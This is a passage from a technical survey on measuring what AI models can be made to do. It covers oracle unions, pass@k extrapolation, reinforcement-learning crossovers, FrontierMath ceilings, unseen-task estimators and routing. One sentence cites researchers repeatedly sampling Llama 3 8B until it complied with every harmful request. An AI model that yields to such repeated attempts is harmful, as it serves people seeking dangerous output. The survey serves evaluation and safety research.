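Cameron and colleagues' correction needs many runs because it uses the same results to choose the best method and to score it. The method with the highest observed average on a task is often one that scored too high by chance, and this upward error is called selection bias. Cameron and colleagues therefore call their estimate only "asymptotically unbiased", meaning that the error vanishes as the number of runs grows.

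The five identical copies show how slowly that happens. The selector's true score is 30%, but an evaluator who picks the copy with the best average on each task and reports that average would expect the following scores.

| Runs of each copy per task | Apparent score of the perfect selector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 200 | 34% |

With one run per copy, the highest average on a task is 1 if any copy solved it and 0 otherwise, so the calculation returns the union. From there, halving the error takes roughly four times as many runs. The error is largest when the methods are identical. When one method has a large lead on a task, it will usually also have the highest observed average, so the error is smaller.

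For *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues ran 21 language models ten times each on every prompt of 16 benchmarks. Choosing models and scoring them on the same ten runs inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. To reduce this error, they computed the inflated score for different numbers of runs, fitted a curve to its decline and estimated where it would level off. They warn that such extrapolation is risky with fewer than ten runs. They also estimated each model's chance of success on each prompt, using a statistical model of how hard the prompt is and how good the language model is at the prompt's topic.

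A simpler remedy is to use half of the runs to choose the method for each task and the other half to score it. This removes the upward error but introduces a smaller downward one, because choosing from only half the runs will sometimes select the wrong method. On average, the perfect selector's true score therefore lies between the split estimate and the estimate that reuses all the runs. An evaluator can report both, and needs more runs if they are far apart.

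*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows roughly how large the error is. The study tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on hard science problems. For each problem, a hypothetical oracle chose how many answers to sample, from 1 to 64, before taking a majority vote. When the oracle chose and was scored on the same samples, it beat a single answer by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Choosing on one half of the samples and scoring on the other, with a maximum of 32 answers, lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. The study's estimate of the real advantage is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

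These corrections concern the selector. As Chen points out, overestimating the selector also makes the difference between the union and the selector look too small, so a modest difference measured from a few runs is not good evidence that luck played little part.

### When the union is attainable

Someone who can run every method and recognise a correct result can solve every task in the union. With the five copies, that person would solve 83% of the tasks. SAT suits this approach because anyone can quickly check whether the values a solver finds satisfy the formula. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* bases its whole analysis on running all the solvers in parallel and stopping when one succeeds, an approach it describes as "extremely easy to use".

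The union isn't biased as a measure of what an idealised parallel run would solve. Cameron and colleagues criticise it as a bound on what a selector could do with one run, but they accept that the virtual best solver also represents an idealised parallel run. The SAT organisers gave both descriptions on one page, and the two uses have coexisted since. An evaluator who reports a union therefore needs to say which use they intend.

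Running every method also requires the compute for all of them. Running 21 solvers in parallel saves time but not compute. If one of them solves an instance in 100 seconds and all of them run until then, they use about 2,100 seconds of processor time. Running the methods one after another and stopping at the first success uses less. With the five copies, this takes 2.8 runs per task on average instead of five and solves the same share of tasks. The order matters more when some methods need more compute than others, since a prompt that needs little may make a much larger agent run unnecessary.

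Fowler and colleagues' headline result depends on this distinction. Choosing the best model for each prompt removed an average of 54% of the errors that each benchmark's best model made. Also sampling several answers and keeping a correct one raised this to 82%, the figure in the paper's subtitle. Fowler and colleagues state that the higher figure assumes a judge that is always right and costs nothing. Without such a judge, a user would solve fewer tasks than the union includes.

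An attacker looking for a working software exploit can try each candidate on a copy of the target and needs only one to work. The union is therefore close to the right measure of risk, and a selector's score would understate it. A company that needs an agent to do a job correctly the first time can't use the union this way. If it can't check the work, a method with a 30% success rate still gives it only a 30% chance of a correct result, however many copies the evaluator ran.

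The union also depends on the number of methods in the pool. Chen gives the example of ten methods that each succeed on 10% of attempts, whose union is 65% if the runs are independent. An eleventh method would raise the union, even if it were a copy of the tenth. If one laboratory tested a model with three methods and another tested the same model with ten, they would report different unions, and readers could learn little about the model from the difference. Chen therefore recommends reporting the pool, the protocol, the number of samples and the computing budget along with the union.

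### How much each method contributes

When an evaluator is deciding which methods to keep in a large pool, ranking them by their individual scores overvalues near-copies of a strong method and undervalues a weak method that solves tasks the others miss. In the 2021 MiniZinc Challenge, a competition for programs that solve scheduling and planning puzzles, the solver Yuck came second to last. But *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* reports that adding Yuck to the winner raised performance from 50% to 62% of what all the solvers achieved together.

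A second measure, the marginal contribution, is how much the pool's performance falls when a method is removed:

marginal contribution of m = performance of the whole pool − performance of the pool without m.

This gives Yuck-like methods the credit they deserve, but it undervalues methods that duplicate each other. If the pool contains two identical methods, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, even if together they account for most of the solved tasks. An evaluator who dropped every method with a zero would lose those tasks.

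Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues propose in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* that each method's contribution be measured by its Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. A method's Shapley value is how much it improves the pool when it is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the methods one at a time to an empty pool. The values add up to the performance of the whole pool, interchangeable methods get equal values, and a method that never improves a pool gets zero.

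For fixed solved sets, Shapley values divide one point per solved task equally among the methods that solve it. Suppose methods A and B solve the same 40 tasks and C solves 10 others. On their own they score 40, 40 and 10. Their marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 10, and their Shapley values are 20, 20 and 10.

The choice of measure changed the rankings considerably in real competitions. In one track of the 2013 SAT Competition, the solver minipure ranked third from last by number of instances solved but second by Shapley value, because it solved many instances that most of its rivals could not. In a 2014 track, the solver with the highest Shapley value, SparrowToRiss, had almost no marginal contribution, since at least one other solver could also solve each instance it solved.

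Fréchette and colleagues used recorded competition results, which again depend partly on luck when the methods are randomised. Each of the five identical copies has a 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7%, chance of being the only one to solve a given task. On 100 tasks, every copy would therefore appear to contribute about seven solutions that no other method could find. An evaluator who wants to credit different strengths rather than extra attempts should measure the pool's performance by the perfect selector's score, calculated from estimated success chances. Each copy's marginal contribution is then zero, and its Shapley value is 6 points, a fifth of the selector's 30.

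The earlier example of 100 tasks and three methods gives the following results by that standard.

| Method | Score alone | Marginal contribution to the selector | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37 | 8 | 17.7 |
| Agent loop | 39 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Tool agent | 43 | 4 | 18.7 |

The agent loop outscores the plain prompt on its own, but removing it would not lower a selector's score, because the tool agent is at least as good on every task. Removing the plain prompt would lower the selector's score the most, even though it is the weakest method alone. Removing the agent loop would lower the union score by about six points, but only because the pool would have one fewer attempt.

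Shapley values still don't fully protect against near-copies. Suppose methods A and D both solve a task and get half a point each. If someone adds a copy of A, each of the three methods gets a third of a point. A and its copy now have two thirds between them, and D has lost credit without getting any worse. Evaluators can avoid this by treating variants of one scaffold as a single method before dividing the credit. Even then, a method's score depends on which other methods are in the pool. SAT solver developers had complained about this kind of dependence in competitions before 2009, where a third solver's results could change the ranking of two others. SAT Competition (2009) proposed that a solver's score should depend only on its own results.

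## What do repeated attempts show, and how far can they be extrapolated?

Running the same elicitation method repeatedly can raise the share of tasks solved at least once. With enough runs, this share approaches the share that the method can solve at all, so evaluators can use repetition to look for a ceiling. But how far the score rises depends mostly on tasks that the model almost never solves, and a limited number of runs provides the least information about those tasks.

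### How to estimate pass@k

The usual estimator of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing programs, and 164 programming problems with automatic tests. The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% within 100 attempts.

The simplest way to measure pass@5 would be to make five attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result varies a lot from one experiment to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the following for values of k up to 100:

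pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n recorded ones all fail. Averaging the result over all tasks gives the benchmark's pass@k.

Suppose a model succeeds on two of ten attempts and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The shortcut of treating the observed success rate of 0.2 as the true chance gives only 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67.

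The shortcut is biased downwards, even though its answer of 0.67 is exactly right if the true chance is 0.2. A model with that chance averages two successes in ten attempts, but the count varies. About 11% of the time it fails all ten, and both formulas then give zero. Averaged over every possible outcome, the first formula gives the correct 0.67, while the shortcut gives only 0.59. This is because a count below two lowers the shortcut's result by more than a count equally far above two raises it.

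The best settings also depend on the number of attempts, k. Chen and colleagues found that one mid-sized Codex model did best at a sampling temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many has to succeed. An evaluator who tunes a method for its average score and then reruns it many times may therefore underestimate what repetition can achieve.

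The formula works only for k up to n, the number of attempts the evaluator has made. Estimating results for more attempts requires some assumption about the tasks.

### Why the curve keeps rising

Chen and colleagues give three sample problems that Codex solves on a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Within 100 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third. More generally, after k attempts a model has almost surely solved the tasks whose success chance per attempt is well above 1/k, and almost surely not those well below it. Any further rise in the share of tasks solved has to come from tasks with very small chances.

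*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated attempts let models solve many tasks that they often fail in a single attempt. It tested several open models with up to 10,000 attempts per task. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite in one attempt and 56% within 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. On many of the tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points.

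Brown and colleagues described most of their curves with the formula pass@k ≈ exp(a·kᵇ), where a and b are constants fitted to the data. When both are negative, the logarithm of the score follows a power law in k. The fit was poor for one Llama model on formal mathematics, and the Pythia models solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

The power law is puzzling because the unsolved probability for any single task shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)ᵏ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the spread of success chances across tasks. Suppose every task has a success chance of 0.1. After 100 attempts, the model would on average have about 0.003% of the tasks left to solve. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share left after k attempts is

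∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1),

or about 1% after 100 attempts. The model solves each task exponentially fast, but there are always some harder tasks for which the process has barely begun.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Let p be the chance of solving a task in one attempt. If the density of tasks with p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the share left unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. Under mild conditions, a power law in the scores also implies a tail of this shape. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. The theory also accounts for an exception, in which researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests and succeeded with every request within their budget. With no tail of near-impossible requests, the success rate rose faster than any power law.

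These formulas all assume that the share of tasks solved approaches 100% as attempts increase, so a fitted power law can't show that a model would eventually solve every task. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible for the model, the real curve would level off at 80%, but over the first few hundred attempts it might look much the same as a curve that keeps rising toward 100%.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies further problems with fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A power law may also appear only at large k. If the unsolved share is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, a fit to early attempts will capture the first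 term and miss the second, which matters more as k grows.

They instead estimate how the chance of success varies across tasks. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each task, and calculate pass@k from it. They also make more attempts at tasks the model has not yet solved, because those tasks determine pass@k at large k. With 10,000 attempts in total, this method predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per task better than older methods did.

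The method assumes that each task's chance of being solved is above zero and stays the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes methods in which later attempts build on earlier ones, such as an agent that reads the error messages from its last program and fixes the program. Many of the methods evaluators would most want to extrapolate work this way.

### Can training shrink what a model reaches?

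Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the training makes successful ones more likely. If this training only makes existing abilities more reliable, an evaluator could learn much of what the trained model can do by sampling the base model (the model before this training) often enough. The base model might even solve tasks that the trained model no longer can.

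In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that this reinforcement learning brings out what the base model can already do and narrows the range of problems it can solve. In their tests, that range was extended by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions.

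One objection is that the base model may reach correct answers by guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

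Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions by hand. A base model had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and on five of the six problems checked from the harder AIME 2024 competition. These samples are small, but they show that lucky guesses don't explain all of the base models' success. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but they relied on a judge that can be wrong.

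Some of the reported crossovers may not have been real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with the usual limits on answer length. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly.

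The length limit alone could create or hide a crossover, because base models tend to ramble and cut-off answers count as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version on 12.2%. There was no crossover at that limit, an uncertain one at 16,000 tokens and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit. Two small models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts, and two with 7 billion showed no reliable loss. Yang also trained four versions of another small model by reinforcement learning and made up to 4,096 attempts on the hardest of 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, but by only 10 to 17 problems, or about half a percentage point. A fifth version,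 trained on worked solutions, finished 24 problems ahead.

Crossovers happen, at least in small models, but they are much smaller than the first plots suggested. They also don't come from a general loss of ability on hard problems. Of two AIME problems that a base model solved on 14 of 128 attempts each, the trained model solved one on 105 attempts and the other on none. On the 1,060 problems, each of the two small models that fell behind failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems that the base model had solved. On those problems, it usually repeated the same wrong answer.

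Yang reports that the crossovers vanish when these problems are left out. At 128 attempts this has to happen, because the excluded problems are by definition all the ones that only the base model solved. Better evidence comes from a further test of one trained model, which failed to solve 13 of 22 such problems after 4,352 attempts at each.

Other training recipes give different results. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but that a larger number became unsolvable as training went on. Models trained with the modified method in *CurveRL* (2026) beat their base models in nine of ten comparisons, at up to 512 or 1,024 attempts.

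Agents may differ as well, because the number of searches they can make per attempt is also limited, and more attempts can't make up for that. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director, then search for that person's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, restarting won't help unless it guesses. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) therefore measures success by both the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the paper's trained agent solved 81 of 100 such two-step questions and the base agent solved 77.

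Zhai and colleagues conclude that training gave the agent new capabilities. But the difference is five questions gained and one lost. If each of those six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

Much like a change of scaffold, reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of success on some tasks and lowers it on others. A developer that wants to know everything its model can be made to do could also run the base model and count it as another elicitation method. Outside evaluators often have access only to the finished model, so they may miss the few abilities that training has made harder to elicit.

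Yang's experiment was also a direct test of extrapolation. Before making the 4,096 attempts, Yang fitted a flexible statistical model to the results of 256 attempts and recorded its predictions. All the later results fell within its 90% ranges, but at 4,096 attempts those ranges were about six percentage points wide, roughly ten times the differences under study. Its best guesses also had the wrong sign of the difference for two of the five trained versions.

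Two hundred fifty-six attempts per task are not enough to distinguish a task the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving on each attempt from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance, because the model will most likely fail every time on either. Over 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the first task at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second. Yang concludes that extrapolations are reliable up to about the number of attempts made per task, and that claims about far larger numbers need attempts on that scale.

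### How much of FrontierMath was within reach

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) used repeated attempts to estimate a ceiling. It covered the 290 private problems in the benchmark's first three tiers, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on its own scaffold and graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had carried out.

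| Runs | Solved by GPT-5 at least once | Solved by ChatGPT Agent at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | no data |

The first doubling of GPT-5's runs added 5.4 percentage points, and the gain shrank by about one point with each further doubling, to 1.5 at the end. From this trend, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems. To check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems chosen at random from those that no model had solved. GPT-5 solved none of them.

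Epoch AI then pooled these runs with others from many models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Together, the roughly 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model solved, while GPT-5's 32 runs added only one such problem. Epoch AI attributes this to ChatGPT Agent being the only system in the pool with web search, since some of the problems depend on obscure published results.

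Epoch AI guessed at a final limit of 70% by adding about seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and six for all the other models. It assumed that up to 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

The 57% and 70% figures pool models as well as methods, so neither is a ceiling for any one model. The corresponding figures for single systems are 46% for GPT-5 and 49% for ChatGPT Agent. Web search may not account for all 14 extra problems, because ChatGPT Agent also differed from the other systems in its model and scaffold. Running GPT-5 with and without search, with the same number of attempts each way, would have been a cleaner test.

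The limit of 70% also depends on how the gains shrink. ChatGPT Agent's four gains were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. Epoch AI describes them as falling by about one point each time, but a fall of about a sixth each time fits the data almost equally well. If the gains keep falling by one point, they add six more points and ChatGPT Agent stops at about 55%. If they keep falling by a sixth, they add another 20 points and it approaches 69% on its own. The choice matters much less for GPT-5, which ends at 50% or slightly below under both patterns. Epoch AI calls its figure guesswork and accepts that the curve might instead keep rising very slowly without limit.

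### Later scores and a faulty answer key

Epoch AI had suggested watching whether later models gained mainly on problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, or on new ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first three tiers, more than all 32 runs of GPT-5 had achieved together. The limit for one model was therefore a poor guide to how its successors would perform.

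New solutions also appeared on the harder fourth tier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. Epoch AI then ran the standard GPT-5.4 ten more times, and one of those runs solved another previously unsolved problem. By then, models had solved 20 of the tier's 48 problems at least once.

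In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the fourth. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows a significant increase in the models' mathematical ability, though the models had not changed.

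The correction undermines the October estimate of what was out of reach. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, however many times it tries. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but the true share was about four times as high. The first three tiers had 128 faulty problems, and the October study had counted 125 as never solved, but Epoch AI doesn't report how many problems are in both groups. Some errors may also have left the answer unchanged. Even so, an unknown and possibly large part of the "never solved" group had been solvable, and some of the ten problems on which GPT-5 failed 132 times may have been among them.

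Brown and colleagues found that one of their models never reached 100% on a set of school mathematics problems, even with 10,000 attempts, because one answer in the key was wrong. Repeated attempts tend to expose such errors. As models get better, faulty problems make up a growing share of those that remain unsolved, so an evaluator should check the unsolved problems by hand before treating them as evidence of a limit.

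Having a computer check proofs can avoid a wrong answer key. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a September 2026 benchmark that does this with 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August. Someone still has to translate the problems into formal language correctly.

### Estimating unsolved tasks from rarely solved ones

Statisticians have long tried to estimate how much a sample has missed. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces the problem through counts of Alpine plants and butterflies, wartime codebreaking and an estimate of how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. These methods estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. If many species are that rare in the sample, there are probably others that it narrowly missed.

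On a benchmark, each task is a species, and a run that solves it is a sighting. Let f₁ be the number of tasks that a method solves in exactly one of R independent runs, f₂ the number it solves in exactly two, and so on. The expected value of f₁ is Σᵢ R·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴿ⁻¹, because any one of the R runs could be the one that succeeds. Dividing by R gives

f₁/R ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴿ⁻¹,

and the right-hand side is the average number of tasks that one run solves after R − 1 others have failed on them. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It is also the last step of the pass@k curve, from R − 1 attempts to R, multiplied by the number of tasks. So if a model solves 8 tasks in exactly one of 20 runs, another run should add about 0.4 tasks.

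Predicting further ahead is harder. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts that t times as many additional runs will solve t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − … new tasks. Suppose the same model also solves 4 tasks in exactly two runs, 2 tasks in exactly three and 1 task in exactly four. If the series is cut off there, another 20 runs (t = 1) should add 8 − 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 tasks. For another 100 runs (t = 5), the formula gives −435 tasks, which is impossible. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimator performs well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond it. Yang's limit for predicting pass@k is similar.

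Smoothed versions give the later terms less weight. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses one that multiplies the term for f_s by the probability of at least s successes in m trials, where each trial succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1) and the user chooses m. In the example, it predicts about 11 new tasks from another 100 runs with m = 4, which is reasonable. With m = 2 it predicts about 9, and 20 runs contain little information about which is closer.

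Li and colleagues used this estimator to measure how much of a language model's knowledge is missing from its answers so far. They asked each model thousands of times to list mathematical theorems or human diseases, checked the names against reference works, and estimated how many more would appear with 100 times as many answers. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases out of an estimated total of 7,564, and GPT-4o named 702 theorems out of an estimated 1,189.

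Other results suggest that these totals depend heavily on the prompt. The estimate was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Claude's estimate was probably lower because it kept giving the same well-known examples, not because it knows fewer theorems. The method estimates what one prompt would eventually bring out, so a model that knows far more than that but rarely varies its answers will get a low estimate.

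The same limitation applies to tasks. However many times Epoch AI had rerun GPT-5 without web search, it could not have used the number of problems solved once or twice to predict what ChatGPT Agent later solved. These estimators also assume independent runs and correct grading. A wrongly accepted answer will often be a task's only "success", so a few grading errors can raise f₁ and inflate the estimate.

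Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate may be too low, which is the wrong direction of error for a safety ceiling. Anne Chao's well-known estimator for the number of unseen species, f₁²/(2·f₂), gives 8 tasks in the example, but this is a lower bound. A large group of tasks with success chances of one in a million would go unsolved in 20 runs. *Forking* (2026) used a Good–Turing estimate to predict how often a familiar stretch of text would continue in a way that was absent from the training data. The estimate followed the trend closely but was too low.

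### What zero successes can rule out

When a model has failed every attempt at a task, an evaluator can still put an upper limit on its success chance. If the chance is p, the model fails n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest chance that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For the 132 failures in Epoch AI's check, the limit is about 2.2%. A model with that chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail 132 times in a row on one task in 20, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The limit should be a little higher, because Epoch AI chose the ten problems partly for GPT-5's failures in the first 32 runs, so those failures were guaranteed. The 100 new attempts alone give a limit of about 3%.

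The check on ten problems also provides only limited evidence about the rest of the benchmark. If GPT-5 could have solved a quarter of the 125 never-solved problems within 100 more attempts, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with roughly 30 more solvable problems, or about ten percentage points of the benchmark. Epoch AI reasonably says the check rules out a "gold mine" of such problems, but it doesn't rule out a total for GPT-5 well above 50%.

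More failed attempts lower the upper limit on a model's chance of success per attempt, but never to zero. It takes about 3,000 failures to lower the limit to 0.1% and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. Epoch AI gives a plausible example in which a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so its chance of solving the whole problem is 1 in 1,024. The model would fail all of 132 attempts about 88% of the time, but with 709 attempts it would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Epoch AI would still count that problem as within reach.

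An evaluator can choose a success chance low enough to ignore, based on how many attempts a user could make. Suppose the evaluator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that someone with 100 attempts would succeed at most 5% of the time. The success chance per attempt must be below about 0.05%, and showing that takes about 5,800 failures in a row, 58 times as many attempts as the user has. Running that many attempts is feasible for a short programming question but rarely for an agent task that takes hours. The result applies only to the elicitation method the evaluator used.

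## How much of the union can someone without the answer key reach?

Computing the oracle union requires the answer key, which a user doesn't have. If an agent writes ten patches for a software bug and one works, the user still has to figure out which one to install. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), which drew eight patches per task from the small model GPT-5.4 nano, therefore treats the union as a measure of what the model proposed, not as a usable rule for choosing among the patches.

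A user can choose before anything runs, by predicting which method suits the task, or afterwards, by comparing the results. In both cases a convenient yardstick is the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (achieved score − best single method) / (union − best single method).

A share of 1 means the user reached the union, a share of 0 means the best single method would have done as well, and a negative share means the best single method would have done better. Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022), in *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches*, warn that the competition version of this score becomes erratic when the gap between the best single solver and the virtual best solver is small. In one collection of problems, the best single solver solved 99.65% of the instances that the virtual best solver solved, and a selector that solved over 90% of the instances scored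 about −19.

### Choosing a method in advance

Routing means predicting from the task which method will do best and running only that one. Most research on routing is about choosing among models, but in *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) held the model fixed and chose among six methods, from a plain prompt to agent loops with web search and code execution. Their router converts the text of a task into a list of numbers and uses a simple statistical classifier to pick a method. They trained it on 532 tasks from ten benchmarks, labelling each with the cheapest method that had solved it, and tested it on 229 others.

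Averaged over four models, the best single method solved 50.3% of the test tasks, the best of five trained routers solved 53.1%, and the union solved 68.9%. The router closed 15% of the gap between the best single method and the union. For GPT-5, the scores were 62.4%, 64.2% and 72.9%, so the router closed 17% of the gap. Zhou and colleagues report closing up to 37%, but they measure from the plain prompt, which is usually a weaker baseline than the best single method. Much of the gain came from coarse distinctions between tasks, since a router that relied mainly on which benchmark a task came from reached 52.1%.

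Asking the model to pick its own method worked less well. Qwen3-Max chose one of the agent loops for 42% of tasks and scored 42.4% overall, compared with 49.8% when it answered directly. For GPT-5, the paper gives two scores, 60.3% and 67.1%, and only the higher one would beat the trained router.

Routers that choose among models do no better. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on four benchmarks and found that the best router closed between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Shihab and colleagues quote the *LLMRouterBench* scores as 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for the union.

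Part of the reason is that a router can't predict which attempts will succeed by chance. Shihab and colleagues define the best score any router could reach using Z, the information it sees before the attempt, as the average over tasks of maxₘ P(method m succeeds | Z). This score can't exceed the perfect selector's, and it is lower whenever the prompt doesn't reveal which method is better. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, even a perfect selector would close only about 45% of the gap.

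The share of the oracle gap that is due to luck varies. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) compared five versions of one image-and-text model that differed only in their training seed. Sampling noise could account for 9.6 of the 11.3 points by which the oracle appeared to beat a single version. When they gave the versions predictable specialities, a router recovered about half the gap. By contrast, *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that the gap on its benchmarks largely remained after repeated sampling. All 21 routers it tested levelled off well below the oracle, so they seem to have missed real differences between the models.

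### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose among several attempts is to submit the most common answer. This requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, but no judgement of their quality.

Voting works if correct attempts agree with one another more than wrong ones do. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. With enough attempts, the vote will almost always be right. If 40% of the attempts instead give the same wrong answer, adding attempts makes the vote almost certain to be wrong. As the number of attempts grows, the score approaches the share of tasks on which the correct answer is the model's most common one.

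Someone without the answer key can fall far short of the union. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed stored answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 128 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right 27% of the time, and voting across attempts levelled off near 43%, while the union of all attempts reached 98%. Voting closed less than a quarter of the gap between a single attempt and the union. Brown and colleagues had already found the cause in the same data, where the model produces correct answers to many problems, but only rarely.

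Software patches are harder to vote on, because two correct patches seldom match word for word. Some systems described in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) first remove duplicates or group similar patches, then vote within the groups.

### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

A verifier checks each attempt separately, so a correct answer doesn't have to be common. The user can keep trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. But if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong attempts, there is a limit to how much retrying can help.

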